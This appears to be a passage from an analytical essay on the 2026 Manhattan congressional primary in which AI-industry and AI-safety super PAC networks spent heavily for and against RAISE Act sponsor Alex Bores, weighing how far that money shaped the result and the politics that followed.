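It is less clear how far the whole network depended on Anthropic. Citation Needed describes the company as the network's chief funder. But Public First Action said on June 30 that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's corporate gift was at most a quarter of that. The rest could include money from Anthropic's staff or investors, but nobody outside the group can tell without a list of donors.

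### Was it a war between OpenAI and Anthropic?

Jack Schlossberg, another candidate in the primary, told Bores that he was caught in "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", and much of the press described the race similarly. Molly White, an independent researcher who follows technology money in politics, told WYSU that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition" between the two companies.

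The description fits OpenAI poorly. Brockman gave personally, and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI denied that Think Big represented the company. Leading the Future's largest donor, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in OpenAI, but it also backs many smaller AI companies and would have reason to oppose state laws even if OpenAI did not exist.

OpenAI employees funded both sides, so the dispute was not simply a contest between companies. By early June, OpenAI staff had made 21 contributions to Bores's campaign, worth $57,500, and Google staff had given $73,800, according to Transformer. Anthropic staff gave more, $186,000.

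Anthropic had closer ties to the race through its gift to Public First Action, its chief executive and staff, and Larsen's investment. But Carson rejected the idea that the network was the company's tool. "It's two philosophical movements fighting it out," he told Brown and colleagues, adding that all of them had wealthy supporters. His description is somewhat flattering to both sides, but unlike the proxy-war story, it accounts for the unions and the OpenAI employees.

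Critics also suspect that Anthropic wants regulation because it would be good for business. It is plausible that Anthropic, which already publishes its safety practices, would find the RAISE Act cheaper to obey than its large rivals would, though the advantage would be small because the law is modest. The more usual charge, that big companies like rules which small competitors can't afford, fits the act poorly because its main duties apply only to large developers.

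Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, traces the fight to Anthropic. The company gave tentative support to an amended version of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed other state bills. Leading the Future launched in August 2025. "Absent Anthropic trying to advance those laws," Kovacevich told Rogelberg, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily."

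The order of events supports Kovacevich, and his argument helps explain why Vlasto talked about Anthropic's money so early. But state legislators wrote these bills, and Anthropic backed SB 1047 only after changes. The industry also had Fairshake's example to follow. Anthropic may have made the investors angrier or quicker to act, but they would probably have wanted a way to stop state laws anyway.

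### The objection to AI money on either side

Bores's rivals used the help he received against him. Fortune (2026) reported that at a debate in early June, Lasher said Bores was telling voters "half the story" by talking about the company trying to defeat him and leaving out Anthropic and "a crypto billionaire". Lasher put Anthropic's spending at $1 million. Amodei personally gave that amount, but Transformer does not list Anthropic among the main donors to Jobs and Democracy or Dream NYC.

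Other critics objected to AI companies' election spending as a whole. In March, Andrabi's *AI Is the New AIPAC* (2026) compared companies like Anthropic to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby that has spent heavily in Democratic primaries, and called the companies' election spending just as deceptive and destructive. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) likewise treats OpenAI's and Anthropic's money as part of the same problem, in which a handful of companies and investors drown out everyone else on how to regulate AI.

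This is a serious objection even for people who agree with Anthropic about regulation. A member of Congress who owes a seat to one AI company's executives and investors may find it hard to write rules that the company dislikes. The objection was also awkward for Bores because he was running as the candidate that tech billionaires feared. He could not legally direct the super PACs, but he could have publicly asked them to stop.

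Bores's defenders argued that silence would have been worse. Bores wrote in The Nation that if the attack succeeded, "a chilling effect will sweep into every statehouse", a line Gizmodo quoted on election day. He saw the divide as ideological, with teachers, tech workers and safety advocates on one side. After the primary, Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone" in supporting AI safeguards.

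That is a good reason to answer the attacks, but it doesn't obviously require spending more than twice as much as the attacker. Spending that much makes more sense if Public First Action was mainly trying to reassure other politicians. A week before the vote, Carson told Brown and colleagues that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and said, "We win either way."

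## Did the campaign against Bores work?

In the count from the week of the election, Lasher had 39.1 percent of the vote and Bores had 35.0, with Schlossberg a distant third. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, put the gap at "a few thousand votes" in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. If that means 3,000 to 5,000, Bores received about 26,000 to 43,000 votes. On that estimate, outside groups spent about $450 to $740 supporting him for each vote he won, and Leading the Future spent about $190 to $310 opposing him. A super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher, or roughly $210 to $350 for each vote Lasher won.

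Leading the Future set out to keep Bores out of Congress, and he lost. It is harder to say how much its $8 million contributed to his loss. The network presumably also wanted the seat to go to someone less keen on regulating AI, and legislators elsewhere to hesitate before writing a bill like his.

### What moved the vote

Lasher had enough advantages in the Manhattan primary to explain his victory without the advertising campaign. Nadler, his former boss, had picked him as his successor. Hochul, whom he had served as policy director, and Bloomberg, for whom he had lobbied in Albany, endorsed him. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported that he campaigned on his long history in Democratic politics and on housing and affordability. According to Rogelberg, he was also the favourite.

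Still, the margin was small enough that Bores would have won if about one voter in fifty had switched to him from Lasher. The attack ads may have decided a race that close, but so may Nadler's endorsement or Bloomberg's money, and the result alone cannot show which did.

Supporters of regulation make nearly the opposite claim. Calvin told Axios that Bores had been polling in the single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that "the backlash from their push" had lifted him almost to victory. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) similarly said before the vote that the ads, mailers and texts seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile in a crowded field.

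The single-digit figure is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than Calvin suggests. Bores had been running for only about a month when the network named him, so any earlier poll would have measured a little-known Assembly member at the start of a race against John F. Kennedy's grandson. Such candidates often start low and rise as voters hear of them. Calvin cited no particular poll. Testing his account would require a series of polls showing whether support for Bores jumped after the November announcement or climbed steadily through the winter and spring.

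"Backlash" could also mean several things. Some voters may have warmed to Bores because technology billionaires were attacking him. Reporters gave him more attention, and donors who disliked the attack spent heavily on his behalf. If that money won votes, the attack helped Bores by provoking donors rather than by angering the voters who saw it.

AI itself may not have angered many voters. Rogelberg reported that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance in a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, David Shor's Democratic polling firm, even though it had risen more than any other issue. The survey was not limited to Manhattan Democrats, who may have felt differently. They may also have cared little about AI and reacted instead to Trump's donors, whom Bores and his defenders talked about constantly.

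If Leading the Future had ignored Bores, he would have faced no attack ads, but he would also have had far less outside help and probably less press. Since the campaign against him drew more than twice as much money to his side as it spent, naming him in November probably raised his vote on balance. The ads could still have cost him votes in May and June, when the network spent most of its money and his defenders were already committed. The network may therefore have helped make him a serious contender and later contributed to his defeat.

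Asked about the result, Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this reticence as further evidence, concluding that the network's leaders knew they were not responsible for Bores's loss. The statement is weak support for that conclusion, because the leaders had other reasons not to celebrate, including the winner's views.

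### The seat went to a co-sponsor of the same law

On election night Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". According to Rogelberg, Lasher then pledged to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as Bores. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supports a moratorium on building data centers. He won the general election on November 3, according to *Mamdani allies Valdez, Avila Chevalier win House seats for New York* (Campbell, 2026). He received about 77 percent of the vote and will take office in January 2027.

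If the campaign aimed to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat, it failed. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* quotes a post by Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House who was about to join OpenAI. Ball wrote that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have backed Bores, and he suggested that Lasher could do the industry more harm than Bores.

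Ball's argument depends on the moratorium. A law like the RAISE Act costs large developers little. A moratorium would hurt them much more, because it would stop them from building the facilities where they train and run their models. But Congress is also much less likely to pass a national moratorium than a modest safety law, so it isn't obvious which man the industry should fear more.

The network also arguably got something for its money. A new member has only one of 435 votes, so what they choose to work on often matters more than how they vote. Bores had technical training, had sponsored an AI law, and would have arrived in Washington as a national figure on the subject. Lasher said his two main goals in Congress were to revive the Democratic Party and to turn it into a real opposition. He will probably vote as Bores would have on most AI bills, but he seems less likely to spend his time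 writing them.

Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress described the other side's loss in similar terms. He told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say that it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". Instead, it got a member who agrees with much of its program but owes it nothing.

### Did the attack frighten other legislators?

When Leading the Future named Bores as a target, it promised to "aggressively oppose" policymakers and candidates across the country who played "political games" with American leadership in AI. Kovacevich thought both networks were spending partly to send signals to other politicians, with the industry's network warning them and Public First's promising them help.

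A threat like this works only if legislators think an attack is likely and would hurt them. Politico, citing one person familiar with the network's strategy, reported that the network was unlikely to run another negative campaign as large as the one against Bores. Calvin said the network had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" but that politicians did not seem to fear it by the end. Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" for Public First but a "strategic victory" for AI safety, because the race had shown how much money the movement could raise.

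Kovacevich was unimpressed, telling Politico, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." He has a point, since a state legislator considering an AI bill could see that Bores lost despite his expertise, a liberal district and $19 million of outside help. Few state legislators could expect that much help. They might also conclude from Lasher's victory that co-sponsoring an AI bill is safer than leading one, which would benefit the industry because a bill needs a lead sponsor.

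The report that the network would not repeat the attack is also ambiguous. Its leaders might have dropped the tactic because it failed, or because they thought one example was enough. The first explanation fits their silence after the primary better, but it rests on a single anonymous source.

Politicians showed little sign of fear afterwards. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won his race for the state Senate. The White House had pressed him earlier in the year to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios reported that he campaigned against AI super PACs and "tech oligarch money" and planned to continue working on AI policy in the Senate. His win shows that a Republican could defy Trump's administration on AI and still be elected. It is weaker evidence about Leading the Future, because White House pressure is a different threat from millions of dollars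 in attack ads.

In July, Illinois enacted a law requiring independent audits of large AI developers, which goes further than New York's law. This suggests that seven months of attacks on Bores, a fellow state legislator, had not deterred Illinois legislators. It doesn't show how they reacted to his defeat, because they must have done much of the work on the law before he lost.

By the autumn, many Democrats running for higher office were attacking the technology industry in their ads. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with paid messages about holding technology companies accountable. It found only two Democratic ads in such races that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight argues that these candidates must have expected to gain votes, because campaigns test their messages carefully before paying to broadcast them. One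 ad in North Carolina attacked a Republican, Laurie Buckhout, for having the support of an AI super PAC.

Tech Oversight, an advocacy group, wants Democrats to keep running these ads, but a count of ads is fairly easy to check. The larger problem is that most of the ads tied technology companies to the cost of living, data centers or corruption in Washington. Bores became a target because he wrote rules for frontier models, and a candidate can run ads like these without proposing any such rules.

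Deterrence is hard to observe because legislators who are deterred never introduce a bill, and they have little reason to tell a reporter why. Measuring it would require comparing the number and strength of AI bills before and after the attack, and accounting for everything else that changed. Politico noted that since November the White House had become more interested in regulating frontier models, and that OpenAI had begun to support stronger state laws and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models. A legislator who felt bolder in the summer of 2026 might have been responding to those changes rather than to Bores's 35 percent.

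Carson said that pressure from Public First's super PACs had helped lead OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. OpenAI declined to comment on the network. The company had its own commercial and political reasons to distance itself, so Carson's explanation is possible but unproven.

### How the press read the result

NOTUS came closest to calling the primary an industry win, describing it as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election and a disappointment for Public First. Rogelberg found no winner, because the successful candidate supported regulation but was not the one the industry network's rival had wanted. Politico presented the attack as a failure that had taken away the network's power to intimidate. Axios wrote that the result was not "a simple tale" of money working and that challenging the industry was not proving "politically toxic".

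These verdicts differ mainly because the reporters judged the campaign against different aims. NOTUS looked at whether Bores won, Rogelberg at who would hold the seat, and Politico at what other politicians would conclude. Politico also relied heavily on Calvin and Carson, who had wanted Bores to win and so had good reason to play down his defeat. Ball's comment on the same point is more persuasive because he was on the other side.

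NOTUS's phrase "competitive election" matters for judging the network's wider record. By late June it had taken part in nearly 30 races, but Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much this can inflate a win rate. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future copied, backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races it entered in 2026. By White's classification, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Backing safe candidates may earn a group their gratitude, but the resulting win rate is little evidence of how much the group can hurt an opponent.

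### From the primary to November

Sledge found that the two AI networks had spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, 42 percent of it on the Bores race. Leading the Future still had $31 million in July, and Axios expected the biggest spending to come in the autumn.

Only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general election races, according to Sledge's analysis in late October. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), which summarizes the same analysis, reported that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by October 26. Less than a third of that went to competitive races, and that was only because the network was supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Public First had spent $1.1 million, all of it in the previous few days.

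Sledge suggested that the New York primary might have forced the industry "to step away from the limelight". Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors corporate money in politics, thought the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and AI. The Intercept also cited a poll commissioned by Guardrails Alliance, one of the groups that had defended Bores. About three-quarters of the more than 3,000 likely voters polled in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had backed. People often overstate how much a single fact would change their vote, and if the finding is right, it also applies to Guardrails Alliance's own candidates.

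A simpler explanation for some of the restraint is that both networks want allies in both parties. A contested general election can help decide which party controls Congress, so a group that spends heavily in one antagonises half the members it hopes to persuade. A primary in a safe seat carries less of that risk, and its winner will almost certainly take office. This would also explain why Public First held back even though polls favoured its position on regulation.

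Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, a spokesperson for the rival group Public First, said that Leading the Future was "going dark" and that its biggest backers were "walking away", but the network still had $34 million at the time. Still, some people close to its donors had lost enthusiasm. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

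Graham lost the race, on which super PACs tied to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan put the network's total general election spending at about $10 million. It had spent about four-fifths as much opposing Bores in a single primary. The network finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

The crypto industry also did badly. The side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). In one of those losses, Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate although the crypto industry had spent $64 million to stop him. His defeat in 2024 had greatly strengthened Fairshake's reputation. White argues that these groups' influence in Congress depends largely on lawmakers' fear of them, and Brown's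 return gives lawmakers less to fear.

This does not show that AI or crypto money makes candidates lose. Both industries' largest expenditures in close races supported Republicans, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) linked the Democratic victories partly to anger over data centers, but many of those Republicans would have lost that year whoever had paid for their ads.

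### Bores after the primary

Bores told The Intercept in October that the spending against him had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". By then he was using that attention to raise money for Who Decides, a nonprofit that he and his former chief of staff, Anna Myers, had launched on September 15 to get Democrats to agree on an approach to AI before the 2028 presidential election. Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, reported that it had already raised $10 million, more than Leading the Future spent against him, and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027.

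The plan is to work in 11 battleground states through organizations already active there. Bores said he wanted to help them develop their own agenda, rather than give them one, and agree on "a shared floor" of policies they could all support. He had done something similar in Albany, where 55 organizations joined the coalition for the RAISE Act. He believes there is little time, because voters have settled views on issues like Medicare but have not yet decided even which questions to ask about AI.

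Bores also said that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary, and 16 members of Congress in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. All were Democrats. The numbers are his own, and the timing suggests that the resignation prompted more of the calls from Congress than the primary did. Even so, politicians afraid of Leading the Future would have had good reason to avoid him.
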